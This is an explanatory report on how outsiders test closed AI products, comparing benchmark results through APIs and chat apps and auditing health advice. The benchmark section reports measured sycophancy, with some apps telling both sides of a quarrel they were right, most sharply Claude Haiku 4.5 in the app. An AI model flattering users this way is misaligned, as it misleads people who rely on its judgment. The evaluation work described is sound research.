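# Testing closed commercial AI products: how outsiders evaluate systems whose prompts, tools and filters the vendor controls

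## What a closed AI product is and how outsiders can test one

A closed AI product is a service, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or an AI search engine, whose vendor controls the instructions, tools and filters around a model and can change them without notice. The model is the trained network, and the product is that network plus everything the vendor has built around it, including the user interface. Vendors often give both the same name, so a sentence about "Claude" or "Gemini" can refer to either.

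Most people use AI through products such as chat apps, but most researchers test models through an API, the programming interface that vendors offer to software developers. With an API, researchers can use a script to send thousands of requests at low cost, and they can set some of the model's parameters. The API and the chat app are different access surfaces, or routes by which a prompt reaches the system. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of long ChatGPT conversations, points out that people who use chatbots do not encounter the API. To learn how the app behaves, an outsider has to run a black-box audit, a test in which the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out.

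### From the chat box to the displayed answer

Suppose a customer asks ChatGPT how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. A Stanford audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini divides the path from such a question to its answer into nine layers (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*).

Input handling, the first layer, turns the typed words into a request. The tester chooses the words and so controls most of this layer, but the app can still change their format. One interface in the Stanford audit converted long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the team's software had to enter the text without pasting.

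The vendor's servers then check the account, and a router selects a model and sends it the question. A tester can choose the subscription plan and the network connection, but vendors may also sort accounts into groups to try out a feature, without showing customers which group they are in. Two people on the same plan can therefore reach different models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for autumn 2026, some Plus and Pro subscribers may find GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort among their default presets, while others find GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. In a company workspace, an administrator can also redirect reasoning requests from the automatic router to a smaller model, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits*.

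Routing can also change in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of safety routing that could send single messages on sensitive subjects to another model. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) reposted on a software blog, Turley wrote that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. An outsider can therefore ask which model is active, but the answer comes from the product under test. In August 2026 users on OpenAI's forum reported, in a thread headed *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), that their messages were still labelled 5.6 Sol when they believed a smaller model was answering. A reply said a team was looking into it. The reports record users' impressions and do not establish that a switch took place.

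Wang and colleagues tested whether results differed between accounts. They put 200 questions about social bias to three accounts per provider, three times each. ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 93.9% across accounts, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Accuracy varied by little more than one percentage point across the Claude and Gemini accounts. With about 600 answers per account, this kind of test would detect a large difference but could miss one of two or three points.

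The third layer is user context, meaning custom instructions, earlier conversations and memory. A tester can switch off the visible features and start from a clean browser, but cannot tell whether the product still uses session tokens or the browser's fingerprint. Visible context also needs careful handling. The Stanford paper says in one place that every question went into a fresh chat, and in another that the 200 bias questions ran in sequence in one session, with earlier questions kept as history. A rerun with a new conversation for each question changed Claude Haiku's accuracy only from 84.0% to 83.1%, and ChatGPT Instant's from 93.9% to 93.7%, so the ambiguity probably matters little for those two.

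Next, the vendor adds the system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the customer's message. Outsiders cannot see or set it in the app. Copies of several vendors' prompts circulate publicly, and Wang and colleagues added such copies to API requests as an approximation, but warned that the texts may be incomplete or out of date.

Inference settings control how the model generates text. Temperature sets how random the choice of each word is, and the reasoning budget sets how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. Developers can set these through the API. In the app, the vendor chooses them, though customers have recently gained some control. For example, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a slider for how much the model thinks per response.

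The serving stack lies below that. It is the hardware and software that run the network, including schedulers, caches and groups of servers. Outsiders cannot set or observe it on either access surface. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults there. A routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a change in load balancing. A misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable next word. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting.

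When people name a system, they usually mean one layer of it, the model version. A customer can pick a name from a menu, and a developer can enter an identifier, sometimes a dated one such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, but neither can confirm which weights produced the answer. In February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. Three days later it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT and left the API unchanged.

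If the model has tools, it may run a web search about rice before answering. Customers can often switch tools off, and citations or banners usually show when a tool was used. Wang and colleagues disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini offered no way to disable search, so they began every Gemini prompt with a request not to use it. They conclude that tools cannot have contributed to the differences they measured. That is too strong for Gemini, because a model can search even when asked not to.

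Output processing is the last layer. The product formats the text, attaches citations and may pass the answer through a safety filter, which blocks or alters text under the vendor's rules. Outsiders see only the final output, so they can easily strip out the formatting but can't recover a sentence that a filter has removed.

### A developer's agent compared with a product

A developer who builds an agent on the same model has far more control. The agent consists of the model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and runs it through the steps of a task. The developer writes the harness and can request the same model version in every run, change one component at a time, and read the logs of every request and tool call. The vendor still runs the model, so some layers stay closed.

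| Layer | Tester using the chat app | Developer building on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Sets the text; the app may repackage it | Sets the whole request |
| Account and routing | Sets the plan; cannot see test groups | Chooses the endpoint; cannot see routing behind it |
| User context | Sets the visible features only | Sets it |
| Vendor instructions | Neither sets nor sees them | Writes the agent's own |
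| Inference settings | Sets a few, on some plans | Sets those the vendor exposes |
| Serving stack | Neither sets nor sees it | Neither sets nor sees it |
| Model version | Picks a name; cannot verify it | Picks an identifier; cannot verify the weights |
| Tools | Can often switch them off; sees traces | Sets them and logs each call |
| Output processing | Sees the finished page | Sees the raw response; vendor filters may precede it |

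Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, shows how access to a product's internals helps its builder diagnose problems. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had complained for weeks that it had become worse. Engineers traced the complaints to three changes in the product. On 4 March, they had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March, they had shipped a caching change with a bug. After a session had been idle for an hour, the bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. On 16 April, they had added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. The API was unaffected, so the model itself, Opus 4.6, had not become worse.

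To measure the effect of the prompt line, the engineers removed lines from the system prompt and reran a broad set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Outsiders could not have run this test. They saw what looked like general, erratic decline, because each change affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule. Even with full access, the engineers took more than a week to find the caching bug, partly because two unrelated internal experiments hid it.

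### Two claims that a test might support

The relation between a tester's question and the answer on the screen can be written as a function:

*answer* = *f*(*prompt*, *hidden components*, *account*, *date*)

The prompt is the tester's text. The account covers the plan, the settings, the stored history and any test group. The hidden components are the system prompt, the vendor's settings, the serving stack, the model version, the rules for tools and the filters. The date is a separate input because the vendor can replace any hidden component overnight and web search results also change. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same OpenAI API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed. The same inputs can also produce different answers by chance, so a tester has to repeat each question. Wang and colleagues asked each of theirs five times.

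A black-box test fixes the prompt, the date and the visible part of the account, and records the product's responses. This is enough to show that the product did something on a particular date. For example, if an app gives dangerous medical advice in 12 of 50 runs from three ordinary accounts on one day in June, that finding is valid whatever caused the advice. It applies only to those accounts and that day. The tester should keep the raw pages, as the Stanford team did, because nobody can rerun the test on the same version once the product changes.

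To claim that one component caused a change is to claim that the result would have been different if only that component had been different. Suppose answers get worse between May and June, and the vendor replaced both the model version and the system prompt in that time. There are four possible combinations of old and new components, but the tester has seen only two: both old and both new. Customers never received the other two, which would separate the causes. With three replacements, the tester has still seen only two combinations, now out of eight. Components also interact. Anthropic writes that the length cap in Claude Code hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. In such a case, it may be impossible to attribute the damage to a single change. Wang and colleagues accept the same limit for outside audits in general, because a researcher who cannot intervene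 on one layer cannot tell whether the cause was a new model version, revised instructions or an interaction of several changes.

There are exceptions where the vendor gives customers a switch. A tester who asks the same questions with memory on and off, in random order on the same day, can attribute a difference in the answers to the switch. But a switch can change several components at once, and this test doesn't separate their effects. In August 2026, for example, moving from a free to a paid ChatGPT plan changed the default model and added a control over its effort.

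### Context validity and the "missing middle"

A test result has context validity if it also holds in the setting where people use the system. Wang and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Mark Schmuckler, who in 2001 divided the realism of an experiment into content, task and context. In a chatbot test, the content is what the tester asks, the task is what the system has to do, and the context is the technical environment in which it runs. A benchmark can use real customers' questions and realistic tasks and still fail on context because it ran through the API. In the Stanford audit, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the apps. An API score is good evidence about the API but weak evidence about the app until someone has compared the two.

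Tests of the app have the same problem to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues used new accounts, turned off memory and history, and disabled tools where possible to keep the accounts comparable. Regular customers seldom use accounts like these, so each control also makes the test less like ordinary use.

Neumann and Singh argue in *Caught in the Cascade*, a position paper of April 2025, that most audits of language models are of two kinds. Some measure the model's abilities and flaws under controlled conditions, and others judge finished applications by their outputs. The memory, system prompts, knowledge bases and safety filters between the model and the application form a "missing middle", and researchers who study these components mostly take them one at a time.

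Their example is a mental health chatbot to which a user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The memory layer retrieves the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. The therapeutic guidelines then select a protocol for workplace counselling, and the safety filter combines these signals with its own risk rules and escalates the case as potential burnout. An audit of the model would show that it recognises distress, and an audit of the application would record the escalation, but neither would show how a passing remark became a high-priority case. Some layers also take priority over others. In OpenAI's published "chain of command", platform rules override a developer's instructions, which override the user's. The developer, the company that deploys the chatbot and the user each see only their own part of the system.

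The example is invented and the paper reports no measurements, so it shows that such chains are possible but not how often they matter. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) borrow a comparison to say that the components are more like a blended soup than a salad, because a taster who notices that something is off cannot pick out the ingredient responsible. They grant that testing the whole application avoids the problem of tracing the chain, but such a test doesn't explain the outcome. A customer deciding whether to rely on the product needs only the outcome, while a regulator deciding which company must repair a fault, or compensate someone for it, also needs to know the steps that led to it.

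### Five audit designs

Researchers were testing closed systems from outside well before chatbots. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues asked how the public could detect discrimination by search engines and other internet platforms. They started from the audit study, which US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the treatment they receive. Because the researchers assign the names at random, a difference in treatment points to the name as the cause. Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to adapt the audit study to software, which differ in which part of the function above the researcher can read or vary.

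In a code audit, the researcher obtains the software and reads its hidden components. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would often work, because platforms guard their code as a trade secret, publishing it would help spammers, and reading a complicated program without its data seldom shows how it behaves. The last objection is stronger for language models, because their behaviour comes from learned weights that have no readable source code. The nearest AI example took place inside a vendor, when Anthropic searched through its own changes to Claude Code, where the caching bug had already passed several human and automated code reviews.

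A noninvasive user audit collects data on what people already do, through surveys or shared records, without interacting with the platform. Because the auditor varies nothing, a finding that poorer users get worse search results could have many causes. The sample must also be varied enough to reveal a difference. People report their own behaviour inaccurately, though browser add-ons that save the pages they see can help. In AI, the closest equivalent is vendors' studies of their own usage logs. In a 2025 analysis, for example, OpenAI reported that 70% of consumer ChatGPT use was unrelated to work. Kirgis and colleagues note that outside evaluators have to take such figures at face value.

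Scraping audits vary the prompt, using a script to send many queries and record the results. A journalist did this in 2014 to count 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix, and the Stanford team's browser tool did it with AI products by entering benchmark questions into three chat apps. As with a user survey, it is hard to tell from a scrape alone what caused the results. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by sending each prompt to the API within seconds of sending it to the app. Contract terms can also restrict scraping. For example, OpenAI prohibits programmatic data extraction on its Enterprise plan.

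In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users whose profiles differ in one chosen respect, as in the résumé study. This lets researchers study subjects that real people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty, but it involves deception and feeds false data into the platform. Kirgis and colleagues used a similar method. They had a second language model write messages as a troubled user, and research assistants pasted these into ChatGPT from new accounts.

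A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with people, paid or volunteer, who run agreed queries and hand over the results. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising of the five designs, mainly because American computer-misuse law and platform terms were aimed at automated access, and a person at a keyboard was unlikely to violate them. Its main drawback is the cost of paying enough testers. In a 2025 AI example, Angelina Wang, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo compared real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions with bare model calls on identical prompts. The design also has an advantage for testing chatbots with memory, because a real customer's account can hold months of conversation that a tester would have to invent for a new sock puppet.

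## The same benchmark questions through the API and the chat window

The most direct way to learn whether an API score holds in the app is to ask both the same questions and grade the answers the same way. Wang and colleagues did this between 6 March and 24 May 2026. They tested seven systems from three vendors: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT; Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude; and Gemini 3 Flash in Fast and Thinking modes. Each system answered 1,458 prompts five times through the API and five times through the app, which produced about 102,000 answers.

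The prompts came from nine benchmarks. Six are old standards on which current models make few mistakes: ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), HellaSwag (choosing the likely end of a scene), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (choosing the word that fits a blank in a sentence). The other three include BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes in questions about people from different social groups, and AA-Omniscience, which tests expert knowledge in fields such as law, finance and health with free-text answers.

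The ninth, AITA, measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. Its 100 pairs of posts come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. In each pair, one post is by a writer the forum judged to be in the right, and the other retells the quarrel from the opposite side, so that its writer is in the wrong. A model fails a pair if it tells both writers they did nothing wrong, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it passes.

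### The paired design and its controls

Some questions are much harder than others, and this variation can easily hide a difference of a few points between the API and the chat window. In a paired design, the researcher puts the same questions to both and compares the results question by question.

Suppose the API and the app each answer 200 questions and get about 90% right. If they answer different questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 3.0 percentage points. If they answer the same questions, only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong add to the error. If these make up 6% of the questions, the standard error falls to about √(0.06 / 200), or 1.7 points.

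Pairing the questions controls for their difficulty but not for differences in testing conditions, so Wang and colleagues turned off memory, history and most tools. They also ran each browser session in a new Chrome profile, with no cookies or site data from other sessions. An operator logged in by hand.

The software sent each question to the API and the chat window within seconds, so an overnight update or busy servers in the afternoon could affect both answers in a pair. The team also tested whether collection time predicted correct answers, after controlling for the question and which of the two received it. The hour of the day explained at most 0.11% of the variation for any system.

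Both sets of answers were graded the same way. A page from an app contains banners, model labels and citation buttons, so a parser first reduced it to plain text. For multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, then extracted the chosen letter from each response. On AA-Omniscience, it graded each answer as right or wrong. The first author checked 1,280 answers by hand, nearly all of which the software had marked as wrong or unreadable, and disagreed with it on 17. This check would reveal right answers marked as wrong, but would rarely reveal wrong answers marked as right because it included few answers that the software had accepted.

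### The accuracy gap

The API's average lead of 3.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 5.58. The estimate comes from a regression in which each answer counts as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not:

*correct* = β₀ + β₁ × *API* + *benchmark* + (*benchmark* × *API*) + *system* + *item* + *error*

*API* is 1 for an answer from the API and 0 for one from the app, so β₁ is the average gap. The term *benchmark* × *API* lets the gap differ between benchmarks and treats the nine as a sample of those the team could have used, which makes the interval wide. In a second calculation, the team kept the nine benchmarks fixed and resampled only their questions. The gap was then 3.19 points, with a much narrower interval of 2.81 to 3.58. That interval describes these nine benchmarks, so the wide one is a better guide to the gap on another benchmark.

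Neither interval accounts for which systems were chosen. In separate regressions for each system, the gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking, and all seven were larger than would be expected by chance. The gap varied more between benchmarks than between systems.

| Benchmark | Items | API accuracy (%) | App accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Rank correlation |
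|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 145 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | 237 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | 93 | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| MMLU | 96 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | 154 | 92.0 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | 133 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 5.3 | 0.50 |
| BBQ | 200 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | 200 | 49.9 | 46.0 | 3.9 | 0.96 |
| AITA | 100 pairs | 79.1 | 67.2 | 11.9 | 0.50 |

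Excluding AITA, the sycophancy test, reduces the mean gap from 3.4 to 2.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap of any system on any benchmark, 28.4 points on AITA. It told both writers that they were in the right in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app. A researcher who tested Haiku only through the API would therefore have found about half the sycophancy rate that the app showed.

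Across the 63 combinations of seven systems and nine benchmarks, the API scored clearly higher in 40 and the app in two, while the other 21 showed no clear difference. The team corrected for the number of tests, since some of the 63 would look significant by chance. Both of the results that favored the app were for GPT 5.3 Instant, which scored 91.3% in the app and 88.3% through the API on HellaSwag, and 93.9% in the app and 91.5% through the API on BBQ. It also scored three points higher in the app on AITA, though that difference could be due to chance.

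Tests of attitudes also show differences in both directions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) compares the scores that models gave a pseudo-scientific claim through the API and on the vendors' websites. GPT-4.1 gave it an average of 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 15.0 and 35.7. The differences also changed over time. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast gave about the same score through the API (74.8) as on the website (71.7). In a later round it still gave 75 through the API, but its website scores had fallen almost to zero. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models on personality questionnaires. The API versions scored lower for hostility and aggression than the app versions. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they assumed that apps carry stronger safety restrictions.

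### Test-retest agreement

An app may also be less consistent than the API, so a customer who asks the same question twice is more likely to get one right answer and one wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured consistency with test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of the same item receive the same score.

Suppose a system answers an item correctly with probability *p*, and one run does not affect another. Two runs are both right with probability *p*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², so they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. Agreement is lowest, at 0.5, when *p* = 0.5, and it equals 1 when the system is always right or always wrong. In the study, five runs of each item made ten pairs. If a system got an item right in four of the five runs, six of the ten pairs agreed, and the item scored 60% for agreement.

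Pairs of runs on the same item agreed 96.9% of the time on average through the API and 94.8% in the apps, a difference of 2.1 points (95% interval 1.8 to 2.4). Both rates are high given the systems' accuracy. The apps answered about 84% of items correctly on average, and if every item had the same 84% chance of a correct answer, only 73% of pairs would agree. Most mistakes must therefore come from items that a system gets wrong nearly every time, so a customer who asks such a question again will probably get another wrong answer.

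Most of the difference in consistency between the API and the app came from ChatGPT. GPT 5.4 Thinking's answers agreed with each other 5.6 percentage points less often in the app, and GPT 5.3 Instant's 3.9 points less often. For the five Claude and Gemini systems, the difference averaged about one point.

GPT 5.4 Thinking's result on WinoGrande needs particular caution. The model scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app, where its agreement was only 77.5%. The standard error of the gap across the five runs was 4.9 points, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs. Most other combinations of model and benchmark had standard errors below two points. The team collected all five runs on 8 March, and a temporary fault or a switch to a smaller model during some of them would produce this pattern. The 19-point gap may therefore not reflect how the app normally behaved.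 Without this combination, the study's mean gap would be about 3.1 points instead of 3.4.

### Rankings

Many readers of benchmarks care less about the score than about which system comes first. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by app score, and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. For seven systems without ties, the formula is:

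ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 56

Here *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. The coefficient ρ is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. If two adjacent systems swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.96.

The correlation averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks and ranged from 0.07 on GSM8K to 0.96 on TruthfulQA and AA-Omniscience. Some swaps in rank were between two systems from the same vendor. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 through the API, 92.4% to 87.3%, but Haiku led in the app, 89.0% to 88.3%. GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant on BBQ through the API but lost to it in the app.

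The low values mostly reflect how close the systems were. On GSM8K, all seven API scores lay between 97.9% and 99.1%, a difference of about three questions on a 237-item test, so chance can easily reorder the systems. The correlation between two batches of API runs would show how much of the reordering is due to chance. On AA-Omniscience, where API scores ran from 14% to 63%, the order hardly changed.

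The ranking of systems by overall score hardly changed between the API and the chat window. Gemini 3 Flash Thinking came first and Claude Haiku 4.5 last in both, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Fast swapped places. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.96. An API ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to large differences between these apps, but is little help in judging which of two close competitors is better in the app.

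### Attempts to reproduce the app through the API

A researcher who could make the API behave like the app would not need to automate a browser. Wang and colleagues tried this with the components that a developer can change. They first added the circulated system prompts to API requests for five of the seven systems.

This made the API about as inconsistent as the apps. Test-retest agreement for the five systems fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, and the remaining difference from the apps could be due to chance. But the accuracy scores still did not match. Wang and colleagues report that the average gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The 45 results they tabulate give smaller averages, 3.8 points before the change and 4.2 after, but also show no closer match.

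The table below shows the direction of the gaps, using averages over the nine benchmarks calculated from the published results. A positive lead means the API scored higher than the app.

| System | API's lead, no system prompt | API's lead, with system prompt | Size of gap, no system prompt | Size of gap, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.0 | −3.6 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 5.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
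| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.5 | −1.3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| All five | 3.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Adding circulated copies of the system prompts to the API calls almost eliminated the API's average lead. Part of the drop came from one extreme result on HellaSwag, where GPT 5.3 Instant fell from 88.3% to 63.0% while the app scored 91.3%. Without that result, the API's lead would still have fallen to 1.1 points. On average, the prompts lowered the API's accuracy by nearly as much as the app does, but on different benchmarks. On AITA, Gemini 3 Flash Fast fell from 85.8% to 55.9%, well below the app's 66.8%, while Claude Opus rose from 79.2% to 88.0%, further above the app's 68.1%. System prompts may well be one reason apps score lower, but the circulated copies do not reproduce any particular app.

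Claude is an example of why such copies fall short. Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for each Claude model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, some chats use this version when web search is off, while others use unpublished versions. The app also seems to add instructions. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule for ending conversations that was missing from its published prompt. Claude replied that the rule came from one of several blocks of text the app adds for particular tools and features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that some versions are unpublished.

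The team did not run this test on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the most obvious explanation for its 28-point sycophancy gap, the largest in the study, remains untested. They write that they used the systems whose prompts were public. But Anthropic's page for Haiku 4.5 contains prompts from October 2025 and January 2026, as Willison notes, both from before the study began.

The team next ran four models at three temperatures and two values of top-*p*, a setting that limits the model's choice of each word to the most probable ones. For any given model and benchmark, accuracy varied by at most 1.6 points, and chance could explain all of the changes. The team also tried three levels of reasoning for each model. The largest range in accuracy was 4.2 points, for Claude Sonnet on HellaSwag, but with only three runs per setting it was not significant. The only significant change was 2.2 points, for GPT 5.4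 on HellaSwag.

Wang and colleagues' evidence is too weak to establish their conclusion that these settings cannot account for the gap. They tested the settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gap for these models averaged 2.4 points, and not on AITA or WinoGrande, where it was much larger.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, the API accepts temperature and top-*p* settings for GPT 5.4 only when reasoning is off. The sampling tests therefore could not cover GPT 5.4 Thinking, the version the team had tested in ChatGPT.

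Turning reasoning on or off had a larger effect than changing its level. On HellaSwag, GPT 5.4 scored between 85.5% and 87.1% with reasoning off and between 92.1% and 94.4% with it on. Reasoning raised Claude Haiku's BBQ score from about 88% to 92% but lowered its HellaSwag score from about 92% to 88%. Anyone imitating an app should therefore first check whether it has reasoning turned on.

### Other explanations for the gap

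The app and the API may run different model versions under the same name, which Wang and colleagues call a central limitation. The evidence on this point is best for GPT 5.3 Instant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Chat*, the API's name for this model always points to the version that ChatGPT currently uses. If so, different weights do not explain its 2.4-point gap. But the model behind that name changes whenever ChatGPT's does, and OpenAI lists no dated version that a researcher could use to repeat the test later.

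One such update may have happened during the study. The news site The Decoder reported, while GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's latest model, that the company had changed GPT-5.3 Instant to use less sensational wording and had redesigned ChatGPT's model menu. The team collected five of the ChatGPT benchmarks in early March and the other four in May, so the results labeled "GPT 5.3 Instant" may come from two slightly different models. Because the team tested the API and the chat window together, an update to both would not create a gap between them, but it would make the March and May benchmarks harder to compare.

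GPT 5.4 Thinking may also have used different amounts of reasoning through the API and in ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues do not report the reasoning level for their main API runs. OpenAI's default for this model is no reasoning, but the main runs scored 94.6% on HellaSwag, far above the results with reasoning off and closest to the 94.4% at the highest level tested. More reasoning through the API than in ChatGPT could therefore explain part of the gap. It cannot explain the gap on WinoGrande, because GPT 5.4 scored 85.4% through the API even with reasoning off, ten points above its ChatGPT score.

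The ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan, and customers on other plans may get a different product. *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the next version, lists how much text Instant can handle at once: 16,000 tokens (word fragments) on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Enterprise. Free users also have no menu for choosing Thinking. Short benchmark questions fit within any of these limits, but long conversations may not.

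Each prompt asked the Gemini app not to search the web, but it may have done so anyway. Searching should have improved its answers to factual questions, yet the app scored lower than the API on AA-Omniscience, by 1.7 points in Thinking mode and 9.8 in Fast mode. Searching is therefore unlikely to have caused the gap, though the gap might have been larger without it.

### The comparison with a model upgrade

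Wang and colleagues also write that switching from the API to the app can reduce performance as much as downgrading a full model version. They compare GPT 5.4 Thinking's average gap of 5.0 points over the nine benchmarks with the 4.5-point difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, both tested through the API.

These numbers measure different things. The 5.0-point gap is for a model with reasoning on, while the 4.5-point version difference is between two models with reasoning off. The 4.5 is also an average of absolute differences, so it counts gains and losses alike. GPT 5.4 Instant scored lower than GPT 5.3 Instant on eight of the nine benchmarks and 14.4 points higher on AITA. The newer model was 1.3 points worse on average, so there was no overall improvement that a downgrade could undo.

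GPT 5.4 Thinking's gap between API and app is larger than the difference between versions only because of the unusual WinoGrande result. Without that benchmark, the gap is 3.3 points and the version difference is 4.0. A fairer comparison uses GPT 5.3 Instant on both sides. The average absolute difference between its API and app scores is 3.9 points, compared with 4.5 between versions. The data support the more modest claim that, for ChatGPT, choosing between the API and the app changed scores about as much as choosing between these two versions.

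### The cost of testing an app

The number of messages a tester can send to an app limits the size of a study like this. Asking each of the 1,458 prompts five times takes 7,290 messages per system. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 messages every three hours. At that rate, testing one system would take about 146 hours, and testing seven one after another would take about six weeks.

The paper does not specify whether the limit applied to each vendor, system or account. On 8 March, the two ChatGPT systems answered all the WinoGrande questions, which took 1,330 messages (133 × 5 × 2). A single limit for the whole of ChatGPT would have allowed only 1,200 in a day, so the team must have applied the limit to something smaller, such as a system, an account or a browser session. The estimate of 146 hours stands if the limit applied to each system, but if it applied to each account and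 three accounts shared the work, a system would take about 49 hours.

The API is far faster. OpenAI lets a developer on its second usage tier send GPT-5.3 Chat 450,000 tokens a minute. If each request used 1,000 tokens, the same 7,290 questions would take about 16 minutes.

Vendors' usage limits can also affect the result. ChatGPT Plus customers can send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours. Once they reach that limit, OpenAI switches their chats to a smaller version of the model. A script that exceeded the limit would collect some answers from the smaller version.

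With so few messages available, a tester has to choose between asking more questions and repeating the same ones. New questions improve the estimate of the app's average accuracy much more. At 84% accuracy, a right-or-wrong score has a variance of 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.134. Two runs of the same item disagree about 5.2% of the time, and half of that rate, 0.026, is the variance between runs. Asking every question five times therefore reduces the variance of the estimate by only about 15%, while using the same number of messages to ask five times as many questions reduces it by 80%.

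Testers still need repeated runs to measure consistency, and the runs are more useful when spread over several days. All five of GPT 5.4 Thinking's runs on WinoGrande took place on the same Sunday, so they don't show whether the app usually performed that poorly or did so only that day.

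## Health questions put to ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the API

Unlike benchmark questions, most questions from patients have no answer key, so researchers who compare health advice from the API and the app have to measure something other than accuracy. In *Challenges of Auditing*, a Duke University study, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared how long and readable the two sets of answers were, whether they invited a reply, which web pages they cited, and which illnesses, tests and treatments they mentioned.

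The team took 50 questions that people had posted on an online medical consultation platform, leaving out any that addressed the reader as a doctor. In April 2026 they asked GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking each question three times through the API and three times in ChatGPT, for a total of 600 answers. Every run started in a new conversation without memory, and the API requests had an empty system prompt. GPT-5.4 ran with extended reasoning and web search, while the API requests to GPT-5.3 used neither.

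In August the researchers added ChatGPT Health to their tests. This part of ChatGPT can use medical records and fitness data if the user connects them, but the researchers did not connect any.

### A feature that activates for only some questions

The researchers selected Health by hand for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about another person's health. The likely reason is that OpenAI intends the connected version for the user's own records, as stated in its help page *Health in ChatGPT*.

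A parent's question about a sick child therefore drops out of the sample, and the results for Health apply only to questions that people ask about themselves. Selective activation can also distort a comparison. Standard ChatGPT asked the user for more information in 76.0% of its GPT-5.3 answers, and ChatGPT Health did so in 91.3%, a difference of 15.3 percentage points. But the first figure covers 50 questions and the second only 42. On the same 42 questions, the difference was 11.1 points, so more than a quarter of the original difference came from comparing different sets of questions. The published percentages imply that standard ChatGPT asked for more information in 101 of 126 answers to those 42 questions, but in only 13 of 24 answers to the other eight.

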